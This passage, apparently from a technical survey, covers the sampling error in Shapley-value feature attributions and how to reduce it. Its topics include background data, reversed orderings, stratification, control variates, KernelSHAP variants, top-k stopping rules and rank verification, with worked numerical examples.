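Monthly income ranks first with marginal imputation. Savings ranks first with conditional imputation, because knowing either income reveals the other and the two share the credit. Marginal imputation credits only the features that the model uses, but it tests the model on impossible applicants whose monthly and annual incomes disagree. Conditional imputation avoids such applicants but requires a separate estimate, for each coalition, of how the features depend on each other. Marginal imputation is better for checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature, while conditional imputation is suited to finding which facts about the applicant were informative.

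### Error from the background data

With marginal imputation, v(S) is an average over a set of rows called the background data. Ideally the background data would be the whole training set, but users often draw about 100 rows to save time. Those rows define a slightly different value function with slightly different Shapley values, and drawing more orderings brings the estimates closer to these different values.

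The rule that made trees easy also gives the size of the shift. The Shapley value for a background of K rows is the average of K Shapley values, each computed with one row as the only reference, so K affects the error from the background as M affects the error from the orderings. If the single-row values have a standard deviation of 0.05, a background of 100 rows gives a standard error of 0.005, even with all n! orderings. Two features with independent errors are then ranked in the wrong order in about 8% of runs if the gap between them is 0.01, and in about 39% if it is 0.002.

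Hwang and colleagues measured this instability on four data sets. They kept the trained model fixed, drew five different backgrounds of 100 rows, and compared the explanations. One data set, used to predict financial distress, has ten features and therefore 1,024 coalitions, which was exactly their budget. The choice of coalitions should have added little or no noise, although they caution that they did not control every source of randomness. For a neural network on this data set, the top-ranked feature still differed in 43% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller data sets, the most common top feature ranked first in 96–97% of runs. The distance between the lists of values looked negligible in all these cases, so checking only the values would have missed the changes in ranking.

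In their example of a refused loan, one run listed credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main reasons. Another run with the same model and applicant listed savings, checking account status and credit history.

Some users summarise the background by its cluster centres instead of drawing random rows. In the same study, this made explanations much more stable between runs, but they often differed from those computed with the full background. For a decision tree on the financial-distress data, the top three features differed substantially in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows. This is probably because a tree's output for an average row is not the average of its outputs for the individual rows. Stability between runs is therefore not evidence that the background is large enough.

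Rankings averaged over many inputs can be less sensitive to the size of the background. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of cement substitutes made from slag, compared backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows and found nearly the same global ranking each time. But the scores were also averaged over ten splits of the data, so the result doesn't show how much a single run would vary.

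Chen and colleagues put both errors into one formula. Let B be the largest value that v can take, with 0 the smallest, and let η again be the largest difference between two value functions on any coalition, here the one in use and the intended one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every feature's estimate φ̂ᵢ satisfies

|φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ| ≤ B · √(2 ln(2n/δ)/M) + 2η

where φᵢ is the intended Shapley value. The first term is sampling error and shrinks as M grows. The second does not depend on M at all. Requiring the sum to be below half the gap Δ between ranks k and k + 1 gives the full form of their top-k condition:

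M ≥ 8B² · ln(2n/δ) / (Δ − 4η)²

With B = 1, η = 0 and the numbers from the 20-feature example, this gives the same 535,000 orderings as before. With η = 0.001 it gives 1.5 million. At η = 0.0025 the denominator is zero, and the theorem no longer guarantees the top-k set for any M.

The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the two errors combine, because η is hard to know. For 20 features, η is a maximum over about a million coalitions. Guaranteeing η ≤ 0.001 with 95% probability through Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would require a background of 8.8 million rows. Chen and colleagues had a harder problem, since their v is a trained network and nobody can evaluate the true usefulness of every set of sentences. Their experiments used 50 orderings for about ten sentences. With outputs between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the first term alone is 0.49. They trained the network to separate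 useful sentences from distractors by 0.15, and guaranteeing a gap of that size would take about 2,100 orderings even with η = 0. They found that accuracy improved with more orderings, and they recommend using more than 50.

*MeClear* (2026), a method for scoring the stored memories of a language-model agent, treats the estimated value function as fixed in its proof and bounds only the error from sampling orderings, not the error in the estimated value function. The guarantee is valid, but a user who reads it as covering the total error will be overconfident.

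For marginal imputation, it is better to draw a new background row for every ordering. The expected value of each contribution is then the Shapley value for the full data set, so the background adds variance that shrinks as M grows instead of a fixed shift. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm already drew its stand-in values this way. *The Explanation Game* (2019) derives a single confidence interval that accounts for sampling both orderings and rows, using the standard error across single-row explanations. The interval needs no extra model runs, but it relies on the normal approximation, so it has no finite-sample guarantee.

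Drawing a new background row for each ordering also reduces computation. Hoeffding's count stays at 535,000 orderings, since every contribution still lies between −1 and 1, but each ordering takes 20 model runs instead of about 1,900 with a fixed background of 100 rows. Bernstein's count rises because the contributions vary more. If their standard deviation doubles to 0.1, the count rises from 3,100 orderings to 7,100, but the number of model runs falls from 5.9 million to about 143,000.

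This solution doesn't work for conditional imputation, because rows drawn at random from the data come from the wrong distribution. The user has to draw the unknown features from an estimate of their distribution given the known ones. Any error in that estimate is part of η, and drawing more orderings or rows doesn't remove it.

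## Getting more from each model evaluation

The value function determines the gap between two players' values, but the variance of the estimates also depends on which coalitions the user evaluates. The chain algorithm lowered that variance for voters whose order was known in advance, and several other methods need no such order. A fair comparison of these methods gives each the same number of evaluations of v, because some use far more per draw than others.

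### Reversed pairs

The simplest of these methods runs each sampled ordering forwards and backwards, and averages each player's two marginal contributions. Not counting the empty and full coalitions, a pair takes 2(n − 1) evaluations, the same as two independent orderings. If the two contributions have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + ρ times the variance from two independent orderings.

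Pairing works best when v has only single-player and pairwise effects. Then

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ_{j in S} aⱼ + Σ_{pairs j, k in S} bⱼₖ

When player i arrives, the value changes by aᵢ plus bᵢⱼ for every player j already present. In the reversed ordering, the players present are exactly those who came after i the first time. Each other player therefore precedes i in one of the two orderings, and the average of the two contributions is

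aᵢ + ½ · Σ_{j ≠ i} bᵢⱼ

This is the same for every ordering, and its average over all orderings is φᵢ, so a single pair gives every player's exact Shapley value. The manual for Lundberg's SHAP software stated this property without proof, and Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved it in *Shapley Values*.

The argument fails once three players have a joint effect. Suppose v is 1 when players 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise, so that each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Player 3 gets all the credit in the ordering 1, 2, 3, and player 1 gets it all in the reverse, so the estimates are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Whichever player arrives between the other two gets nothing. Mayer and Wüthrich give an example with five players in which the last three have such a joint effect. One ordering and its reverse gave the exact values for the first two players. Players 4 and 5 had true values of 0.60 and 0.78, but their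 estimates were 1.48 and 0.34, which put them in the wrong order.

Pairing each ordering with its reverse can also make the estimates worse. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of three warning signs are present. The second sign to arrive changes the output in both an ordering and its reverse, so the reverse adds no information and half the evaluations are wasted. The same happens with majority voting. In the Electoral College, where 270 of 538 votes win, the state that brings the total to 270 is the same in an ordering and its reverse unless the states before it hold exactly 269 votes.

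| Value function | Correlation ρ | Variance relative to independent orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Two players needed together | −1 | 0 |
| Three players needed together | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ten players needed together | −1/9 | 8/9 |
| Any two of three players enough | +1 | 2 |

The two orderings in a pair are dependent, so a user should count each pair as one independent draw. A pair's average can range as widely as a single contribution, so Hoeffding's bound requires as many pairs as it would independent orderings, which doubles the number of orderings needed for the guarantee. Only formulas that use the variance can show a saving from pairing, and the user has to compute that variance from the pair averages. In a four-player test by Mayer and Wüthrich, standard errors calculated this way closely matched the spread over 1,000 repeated runs, even at the smallest sample size of 256 pairs.

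### Sampling by position

A player's contribution often depends on how early the player arrives, so stratified sampling estimates the mean contribution at each position separately. Player i is equally likely to arrive at each of the n positions, so φᵢ is the average of the n position means. If μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the contribution at position j, the variance of one ordinary draw is the average of the σⱼ² plus the variance of the μⱼ. Drawing the same number of contributions at every position removes the second term. Making the number of draws at each position proportional to σⱼ reduces the variance per draw further, from the average of the σⱼ² to the square of the average σⱼ.

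*Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling with optimum allocation* (Castro, Gómez and colleagues, 2017) proposed this allocation for Shapley values. The method is ideal when v(S) depends only on the size of S, because one draw at each position then gives the exact value. However, sampling a contribution at a chosen position takes two evaluations, while an ordering yields nearly one contribution per evaluation. Stratification therefore has to halve the variance to match the accuracy of sampling orderings with the same number of evaluations.

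Stratification also needs a pilot sample to estimate each σⱼ. Mitchell and colleagues put the minimum at 2n² contributions, which is 22,898 for a data set with 107 features. They left stratification out of their tests on that data set and on one with 90 features. In their 2021 comparison of existing methods on boosted trees, reversed pairs had the lowest error on all six data sets. Stratification did worse than reversed pairs even though counting contributions instead of evaluations favoured it.

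### Orderings chosen to disagree

Reversal is only one way to make two orderings negatively correlated. Illés and Kerényi (2019), in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling*, tried to learn a better way for each game. Their algorithm draws trial orderings, swaps two positions at a time, and measures the correlation between the player's contributions before and after each swap. It then matches the positions into pairs with the lowest correlations and applies all those swaps together to every new ordering.

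One test game has 100 players in a ring around a central supply. Connecting a player to the supply costs 101, connecting two neighbours costs 1, and v(S) is the cost of the cheapest network that serves S. After 1,000 trial orderings, the learned rule reduced the standard error to 57% of plain sampling's when each method had a total budget of four million contributions. When the budget was 1.7 million, the search used 98% of it, and the standard error was 3.2 times plain sampling's.

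The learned rule was close to a complete reversal, and the exactness argument explains why. The cheapest network serving S costs 101 for each player in S, minus 100 for each pair of neighbours in S. These are all single-player and pairwise effects, except in the full ring, where the last link saves nothing. Each player's true value is 2, and a reversed pair estimates it as 1 in 98% of draws and 51 in the other 2%. The variance is about one sixty-seventh of that from two independent orderings, and reversing an ordering requires no search.

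The algorithm found strong negative correlations in five of the eight games. In three of those five, besides the ring, direct calculation shows that pairing each ordering with its reverse gives exact values, so the learning step was mostly unnecessary where it succeeded.

It failed in two voting games and in a cost-sharing game where most contributions are zero. Illés and Kerényi show that no pairing could have helped much in these games. If a contribution is 1 with probability p, where p is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise, the correlation between paired contributions cannot be below −p/(1 − p). For 100 equal voters that is about −0.01, so the best pairing lowers the variance by 1%.

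Mitchell and colleagues extended the idea from pairs to whole sets of orderings spread evenly over all n! possibilities. They tested four ways to build such a set:

- Kernel herding adds orderings one at a time, each as different as possible from those already chosen, where difference depends on how many pairs of players two orderings rank oppositely.
- Bayesian quadrature does the same and also gives the orderings unequal weights.
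- The orthogonal method treats orderings as points on a sphere, with each ordering opposite its reverse. It picks n − 1 perpendicular directions and their opposites, which gives 2(n − 1) orderings.
- The Sobol method places a standard evenly spaced sequence of points on the same sphere.

In theory, herding's error can shrink in proportion to 1/M instead of 1/√M. In the tests, herding and Bayesian quadrature did well with 8 and 10 features but had higher error than reversed pairs with 90 and 107. The orthogonal method had lower error than reversed pairs on all six data sets once the sample was large enough. The Sobol method had higher error than reversed pairs on four of the six. But when explaining an image classifier with 256 tiles as players, it had the lowest error on all eight images.

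The gains shrink as the number of players grows. Mitchell and colleagues calculated a score that bounds the worst-case error of each set of orderings. For 1,000 orderings of ten players, herding scored 0.013, about half the 0.027 for reversed pairs. For 200 players, the best reported score was 0.023 against 0.027. Herding also took about four minutes to choose 1,000 orderings of 200 players, while the Sobol method took two seconds.

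Using a spread-out set of orderings makes it harder to judge whether a ranking has settled. The orderings in a set depend on one another, so the set counts as one draw and can't provide an estimate of its own error. To estimate the error, the user has to split the budget into several independent sets and compare their results.

### Regression on sampled coalitions

KernelSHAP's regression rests on Lundberg and Lee's proof that the Shapley values are the solution of a weighted least-squares problem. Among all φ₁, …, φₙ that add up to v(N) − v(∅), they minimise

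Σ_S w(S) · [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i in S} φᵢ ]²

where the sum runs over every coalition except the empty and full ones, and

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

Here C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to w(S) and solves the same problem using only the sampled coalitions.

In an unbiased variant, each evaluation updates every player's estimate. The user draws a size s with probability q_s, then a random coalition S of that size. Each member of S receives v(S)/(s·q_s), and each non-member receives −v(S)/((n − s)·q_s). Each player's estimate is the average of these credits over the sample, plus (v(N) − v(∅))/n. In the four-voter game, the coalition {1, 2} wins, so if the three possible sizes are equally likely, drawing {1, 2} adds 3/2 to the scores of voters 1 and 2 and subtracts 3/2 from those of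 voters 3 and 4.

In an ordering, an evaluation affects only the player who has just arrived and the one who arrives next. Here it affects all n. But each credit is proportional to v(S) itself, not to a difference between two similar coalitions, so it is noisier. A formula from Li and colleagues makes it possible to weigh the two. With the best distribution of sizes and a constant subtracted from v, the expected sum of squared errors after T evaluations is at most

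n · D · Var(v) / T, where D = (Σ_s 1/√(s(n − s)))²

Var(v) is the variance of v over the sampled coalitions. D is 6.2 for 20 players and approaches π² as n grows. For orderings, the corresponding sum is about n · Σσᵢ² / T, where σᵢ² is the variance of player i's contributions. Sampling coalitions is therefore better than sampling orderings when D · Var(v) is smaller than Σσᵢ².

Whether sampling orderings or sampling coalitions takes fewer evaluations depends heavily on the game. In the Electoral College, each ordering has one pivot, so Σσᵢ² is just under 1, while D · Var(v) is about 1.9. Sampling orderings therefore reaches the same accuracy with about half as many evaluations. For the model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its 20 features are 1, Σσᵢ² is 20 and D · Var(v) is about 1.5, so sampling coalitions takes about one-twelfth as many evaluations as sampling orderings.

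Mayer and Wüthrich compared sampled orderings with KernelSHAP's sampled coalitions, using pairing in both methods, so that each coalition came with its complement. In a ten-player game with strong interactions, a pair of orderings gave a smaller error than a pair of coalitions but took about ten times as many evaluations. For the same number of evaluations, coalitions were more accurate. Both methods need 2(n − 1) evaluations to give exact values when v has only single-player and pairwise effects. Orderings also have an advantage when the players fall into groups that don't interact, because every ordering gives each group exactly the right total and KernelSHAP does not.

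### Subtracting a function with known values

Shapley values are additive across games, so a user can choose any function h whose Shapley values are easy to compute, estimate the Shapley values of v − h by sampling, and then add those of h. The function h is called a control variate. The sampling error now depends on the size of v − h, so the estimate needs fewer evaluations when h is closer to v.

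Subtracting even a constant from the model's output can make a large difference. Suppose the output v averages 0.9 across coalitions, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average of v² is 0.8125, and subtracting 0.9 from v reduces it to 0.0025. This cuts the main term in the error of the unbiased coalition method by a factor of 325. It doesn't help when sampling orderings, because the constant cancels in every marginal contribution.

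Adalina, Li and colleagues' method, subtracts the running average of the sampled values, so it needs no extra evaluations to find the constant. They prove that its expected squared error exceeds that of the best possible constant by at most a term that shrinks as 1/T². On 12 data sets with 32 to 3,072 features, Adalina did consistently well for several values related to the Shapley value. For the Shapley value itself, the unbiased form of KernelSHAP was sometimes much better. It subtracts a multiple of the coalition's size instead, which can help because a model's output often rises or falls steadily as more features become available.

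Pairing coalitions with their complements also removes constants, since it replaces v(S) with half the difference between v(S) and v(N∖S). Li and colleagues prove that pairing lowers the error whenever v(S) · v(N∖S) is positive on average, as it is for any v that never changes sign. In their tests with outputs of both signs, pairing sometimes increased the error. Once the constant is gone, pairing helps mainly if a coalition and its complement tend to have high values together. In majority voting they don't, because the complement of a winning coalition loses.

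Ordinary KernelSHAP implicitly uses a control variate. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that weighted averages and regressions have the same leading error term, which is the variance of the weighted difference between the value function v and the control variate h, divided by the number of sampled coalitions. For the unbiased method, h is zero. For KernelSHAP, it is the best additive approximation to v. PolySHAP, from Fumagalli and colleagues, adds products of features to the regression, so its h can include interactions. This requires fitting more coefficients. Including all pairwise products brings the total to 210 for 20 features and 5,050 for 100, which is too many to fit with a small number of model evaluations. Reversing orderings or pairing coalitions removes pairwise effects without fitting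 them.

A tree model can also serve as h, because TreeSHAP computes a tree's Shapley values exactly. In 2025, Witter and colleagues fitted a tree model to the evaluated coalitions and used sampling only to correct the remaining error.

### What the newer guarantees are worth

Much of the recent theory concerns how often to draw each coalition size. Leverage-score sampling, named after a statistic that measures how strongly one observation influences a regression, makes all sizes equally likely here, as an ordering does. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues analyzed all the KernelSHAP variants together in *A unified framework for provably efficient algorithms to estimate Shapley values* (2025) and proposed a compromise between the two older distributions. The table gives each rule's sampling probabilities for 20 players, with the growth rates that Li and colleagues later proved for the unbiased variants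 when v is bounded.

| Sampling rule | Chance of size s is proportional to | Size 1 or 19 | Size 10 | Sufficient evaluations grow as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1/(s(n − s)) | 29.7% | 2.8% | n ln n · ln(1/δ)/ε² |
| Leverage scores | the same for every s | 10.5% | 5.3% | n ln n · ln(1/δ)/ε² |
| Compromise | 1/√(s(n − s)) | 18.5% | 4.0% | n · ln(1/δ)/ε² |

Like Adalina's guarantee, these bounds limit the square root of the sum of squared errors, which is a stricter target than limiting each error separately. Their constants are also large. For 20 features, an output between 0 and 1, ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, the compromise rule's guarantee requires about 18 million evaluations, compared with 10.2 million from Hoeffding's inequality for orderings and 1.05 million for the exact calculation.

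Despite its better growth rate, the compromise isn't best for every model either. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues constructed a value function for which the compromise does worse than leverage-score sampling by a factor that grows with √n. The assumptions behind the table don't cover this function, because its largest value grows with n.

Liu and colleagues designed their method, EASE, to reduce the actual error rather than the worst-case error. EASE uses a fifth of the budget for a pilot sample, from which it fits h and finds the coalition sizes where v − h is largest. It then samples those sizes more often, much as stratified sampling samples more from positions with high variance. To keep the estimate unbiased, it fits h on one half of the new sample and corrects it with the other half.

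On artificial games with 40 players, in which three-quarters of the variation came from interactions of three or more players, EASE had a lower error than PolySHAP and two other recent methods at equal numbers of evaluations. In each comparison, EASE used an h of the same form as its rival's, so the gain came from better sampling and fitting. On six real tasks with 16 to 101 players and budgets of up to 200 evaluations per player, EASE had the lowest error over most of the range, with clear gains on image explanations and on two tasks that score American states as sources of training data. The gains were small on three tables of ordinary features, apparently because a nearly additive h already explained most of the output.

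### Storing repeated coalitions

Different orderings often pass through the same coalition, especially near the beginning and end. If v always returns the same number for the same coalition, the user can store each value and reuse it. This doesn't change the estimates, so every guarantee still holds.

Storing values saves a smaller share of the evaluations as the number of players grows. If there are C coalitions of a given size, the expected number of different ones after M orderings is C · (1 − (1 − 1/C)^M). With M = 100, storing values cuts the evaluations from 902 to about 481 for 10 players, and from 1,902 to 1,686 for 20. For 100 players it saves less than 1%.

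Storage also caps the cost at 2ⁿ evaluations, but a user who comes close to that number might as well compute the exact values.

Storing values is most useful when there are few players and v is slow to compute. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, recommend it for explanations in which each evaluation estimates the effect of setting several variables at once. They derive the expected number of different coalitions so that a user can choose M to cover a given share of them. They also use the causal graph to reduce the number of coalitions that need evaluating.

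Storing values is harmful when v is random. If accuracy varies between training runs, a stored value repeats one run's error in every later ordering that passes through the coalition, and more orderings don't average it out. Storing values causes the same problem when each ordering draws a new background row, because the value then depends on the row as well as the coalition.

### Lower average error and close pairs

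Nearly all these comparisons use the squared error averaged over all players, which can hide a worse result for one close pair.

Suppose a model has 19 features. Sixteen of them form eight pairs, and each pair adds 1 to the output when both its features are present. The other three, A, B and C, add 1 when at least two of them are present, and A adds another 0.1 by itself, so A's Shapley value is 0.1 higher than B's. Pairing each sampled ordering with its reverse gives exact values for the sixteen paired features but doubles the variance for A, B and C, compared with the same number of independent orderings. With 200 orderings, this makes the total squared error 3.5 times smaller, but by the normal approximation it raises the chance of ranking B above A from 4% to 11%.

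Reusing evaluations has the same problem. In the unbiased coalition method, a coalition that contains both A and B, or neither, credits them equally and adds nothing to the estimated gap between them. With 1,000 players, KernelSHAP's sampling rule draws a coalition containing exactly one of a given pair only about 13% of the time. Making all coalition sizes equally likely raises that to about 33%.

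A user who needs to rank one close pair of players should therefore compare methods by the variance of the difference between those two players' estimates. The user can measure this variance with a pilot run of each method. The error formula of Liu and colleagues also applies to any weighted combination of Shapley values, so the user can choose h and the sampling rule to minimise the error in that difference instead of the total error over all players.

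## Stopping when the ranking has settled

The guarantees that assume nothing about the model require hundreds of thousands of orderings for 20 features. Most rankings need far fewer, because the contributions of two features usually vary much less than their range allows. A user can measure this variation in a short pilot run, then calculate how many orderings it takes to separate the two features.

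### A pilot, a count and a fresh sample

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before sampling, choose the ranking target, the failure probability δ, the smallest gap Δ worth resolving and the largest affordable number of evaluations.
2. Draw a pilot of about 100 orderings and store every feature's contribution in every ordering.
3. Pick out the pairs that decide the target, such as the features on either side of the cutoff for a top-k list. Estimate how much the difference between them varies.
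4. Calculate the number of orderings M for the most variable of these pairs, and draw M new orderings.
5. Test the pairs once, using only the new orderings, and report any pair that fails the test as unresolved.

In step 3, the user subtracts one feature's contribution from the other's within each ordering. This gives a list of independent differences whose mean is the true gap. Let σ be their standard deviation. By the central limit theorem, the average of M differences is approximately normal with standard error σ/√M. A 5% test declares the pair separated when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a gap of Δ, this happens with probability of about Φ(√M · Δ/σ − 1.96), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for M gives

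M = ((1.96 + b) · σ/Δ)²

where b is 0 for a 50% chance of separating the pair and 0.84 for an 80% chance.

Suppose σ is 0.05 and Δ is 0.01. The formula gives 96 orderings for a 50% chance of establishing which value is larger, and 196 for an 80% chance. After 96 orderings, the two estimates are in the right order in 97.5% of runs, but the difference between them is large enough to establish that order in only half of runs.

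A user may also want to compare the leading feature with each of the other 19 and have all the conclusions hold at once. Dividing the 5% error rate evenly among the 19 comparisons raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.01 standard errors. Separating the close pair with 80% probability then takes about 370 orderings, or 7,032 evaluations.

The standard deviation has to be computed from the difference between the two features' contributions in each ordering, because sharing orderings makes their errors correlated. In the four-voter game, each ordering has only one pivot, so voters 1 and 2 never both score. Their separate variances add up to 0.43, but the variance of the difference is 0.64, so an ordering count based on the sum would be a third too small. In games where the errors are positively correlated, the sum gives too many orderings.

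The pilot estimates σ much more precisely than the gap. With 100 orderings, the estimate of σ is typically within about 7% of the truth if the differences are roughly normal. The estimate of a 0.01 gap has a standard error of 0.005, so the pilot could easily show 0.005 or 0.015. The formula gives 784 orderings for a gap of 0.005 and 87 for a gap of 0.015, so it is safer to set Δ to the smallest gap that matters for the decision and take only σ from the pilot.

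### Why checking until the ranking looks settled fails

Many users skip the calculation and add orderings until the ranking stops changing. This is a weak test because, even when two features are tied, their estimated order never changes while the user doubles the number of orderings in about 50% of runs.

Testing a pair repeatedly until the difference becomes significant has a related problem, because each check is another opportunity for a large difference to appear by chance. The table shows how often a 5% test finds a significant difference between two tied features when the user checks at equal intervals and stops at the first one.

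| Number of checks | Chance of separating a tied pair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |

With no limit on the number of checks, the chance of wrongly finding a difference between two players with equal Shapley values approaches 100%. The average difference shrinks as orderings accumulate, but its size in standard errors keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

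A user who wants to check several times can use a design long used in clinical trials, with a fixed number of checks and higher thresholds. With five checks, one common design requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors each time. Another starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the last check, so it stops early only for very large differences. In the running example, the second design raises the maximum number of orderings only from 196 to about 202.

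If the number of checks isn't fixed, the user needs a confidence sequence. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a method for evaluating game-playing agents, defines this as a series of intervals that all contain the true value, at every sample size at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. One version for a pair of features declares them separated when the average difference exceeds

√( (1 + 50/M) · ln((M + 50)/(50δ²)) )

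standard errors. With δ = 0.05, this threshold is about 3.06 after 235 orderings. A pair with σ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.01 typically reaches it at about that point, compared with 96 orderings for a single test. The user pays about 2.4 times as many orderings for the freedom to check after every one.

### Sampling only the features at the cutoff

A top-k list doesn't require equally precise estimates for every feature. In 2023, Kariyappa and colleagues used this to reduce the number of evaluations needed to explain a loan rejection. They treated the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each feature is a machine, and each sampled contribution is a payout.

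Their baseline samples until the confidence interval of every feature is narrower than ε. This wastes effort on a feature with highly variable contributions that is clearly in the top k. Their method, SamplingSHAP@k, works differently:

1. Sample every feature a minimum number of times and compute an interval for each.
2. Put the k features with the highest estimates on the list.
3. Find the listed feature h whose interval reaches lowest, and the omitted feature ℓ whose interval reaches highest.
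4. Stop if the top of ℓ's interval is at most ε above the bottom of h's interval. Otherwise sample h and ℓ once more and return to step 2.

If every interval contains its true value when sampling stops, no omitted feature can have a Shapley value more than ε above that of a listed one. Allowing this error lets the method finish even when two features are tied at the cutoff.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested the method on neural networks trained on four credit data sets. They explained only rejected applications, looked for the top four features, and set ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶. They also applied the new stopping rule to KernelSHAP, which can't sample individual features because its regression estimates all the Shapley values together. The table gives the average number of evaluations per explanation.

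| Data set | Features | Sampling, all intervals narrow | SamplingSHAP@k | KernelSHAP, all intervals narrow | KernelSHAP@k | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 397,607 | 27,982 | 221,114 | 27,632 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 23 | 95,641 | 9,221 | 59,230 | 12,986 | 8.4 million |
| UCI Credit Approval | 15 | 53,460 | 14,485 | 34,336 | 7,275 | 32,768 |
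| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 10,501 | 3,184 | 6,883 | 5,593 | 2,048 |

The saving is 14-fold on German Credit and 10-fold on the home-equity data. But on Give Me Some Credit, computing the exact values from all 2,048 coalitions would take fewer evaluations than any of the four methods used.

SamplingSHAP@k's guarantee is not fully justified, because the algorithm checks its intervals after every pair of samples but uses the width for a single check. It also assumes normally distributed estimates. The tiny δ makes these problems less serious, since with 61 features each interval extends about 5.6 standard errors either side of the estimate. A user who sets δ = 0.05 has much less margin for error and should use a confidence sequence.

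Choosing what to sample based on earlier results also biases the averages. If a feature's first samples happen to be low, the method may stop sampling it, and its estimate stays low. *SkillShapley* (2026), which scores how much each step of a skill contributes to a language-model agent's performance, samples uncertain groups of coalitions more often and describes its result as a biased approximation for recovering the ranking. Scores from such a method are better suited to choosing a shortlist than to setting payments.

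### Comparing features on the same coalition

SamplingSHAP@k samples contributions for h and ℓ separately, so part of the difference between them arises because the two features joined different coalitions. Kolpaczki and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on antithetic sampling, removed much of this noise by comparing all the features on the same coalition.

Each round of the method draws a size uniformly from 0 to n, then a random coalition S of that size. For each player i, it records v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∖ {i}), the difference i makes to the value of S, whether or not i is already a member. A round takes n + 1 evaluations of v, one for S and one for each player added or removed.

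The estimates are unbiased. Player i's contribution to a coalition T of t other players comes up when S is T or T ∪ {i}. These two draws have probabilities t!(n − t)!/(n + 1)! and (t + 1)!(n − t − 1)!/(n + 1)!, which add up to t!(n − t − 1)!/n!, the weight of T in the Shapley formula.

Suppose that ten players are worth 1 together and nothing otherwise, except that player A also adds 0.05 alone. In an ordering, the last player to arrive gets the whole 1, so the difference between A's and B's contributions has a variance of 0.2. With a shared coalition S, every player gets the same credit when S is the full set. A's and B's credits differ by more than the 0.05 only if exactly one of them is missing from S and everyone else is present. The variance of the difference is then 0.018, eleven times smaller. After 100 orderings, B ranks above A in about one run in eight, compared with fewer than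 one in a thousand after 100 rounds with shared coalitions.

Kolpaczki and colleagues then combined the shared coalition with SamplingSHAP@k's stopping rule and its choice of two features, and called the result CMCS@K. Each of its later rounds takes three evaluations, one for S and one for each of the two contenders. They compared the methods on ten games with 10 to 20 players, with k = 5, ε = 0.0005 and δ = 0.01, and averaged over 200 runs. Some of the games score features by a model's test accuracy after retraining, and others by a single prediction. The table shows five of the games.

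| Game | Players | SamplingSHAP@k | Shared coalition, all players | CMCS@K | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, accuracy | 20 | 21,939 | 56,738 | 16,437 | 1,048,576 |
| Bank Marketing, accuracy | 16 | 15,124 | 39,144 | 12,000 | 65,536 |
| Wine, accuracy | 13 | 34,953 | 120,859 | 29,913 | 8,192 |
| Image classifier, one prediction | 14 | 135,851 | 578,670 | 108,267 | 16,384 |
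| Film-review sentiment, one prediction | 14 | 626,346 | 3,351,274 | 568,261 | 16,384 |

CMCS@K used 9% to 25% fewer evaluations than SamplingSHAP@k in all ten games. The 9% saving, on the sentiment model, is well within the noise because the number of evaluations varied greatly between reviews. Focusing on the two contenders reduced evaluations much more than sharing the coalition did. Sampling all the players in every round took 2.6 to 5.9 times as many evaluations as CMCS@K.

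In six of the ten games, even CMCS@K used more evaluations than an exact calculation would. The tolerance of 0.0005 is very strict, and the method evaluates the same coalitions repeatedly.

Older bandit rules didn't do better. One permanently accepts or rejects players in successive phases, and another samples next the player that best combines closeness to the cutoff with few samples so far. A phase-based rule doesn't fit the shared coalition, because it assumes independent samples. The comparisons didn't include orderings paired with their reverses.

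### Testing the ranks directly

*Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) shows which ranks to trust in a finished set of estimates. It tests every pair of features and adjusts for the number of tests. If feature A is significantly below feature B, then A can't be first and B can't be last. Combining these limits gives a range of possible ranks for every feature. But 20 features form 190 pairs, so each test has to meet a very strict threshold.

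Claiming only that the leading feature is truly first needs no such adjustment. The claim requires the leader to beat every rival in a separate test. If the claim is false, some rival is at least as important as the leader, and the leader can pass every test only if the test against that rival wrongly succeeds. The probability of that is at most δ, however many other tests there are.

The user also picks the leader after looking at the data, which favours features whose errors happened to be positive. Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, correct for this with a p-value that is conditional on the leader having come first:

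p = (1 − Φ(z)) / (1 − Φ(t))

Here z is the difference between the leader and the rival, measured in standard errors, and t is the smallest value of z at which the leader would still have come first. When the rival is the runner-up, t is 0 and the denominator is 1/2, so p is the ordinary two-sided p-value. The leader's rank is verified if p is at most δ for every rival. In the running example, if only one rival is close, this takes 196 orderings, the same as a single test, instead of the 370 needed for 19 separate claims.

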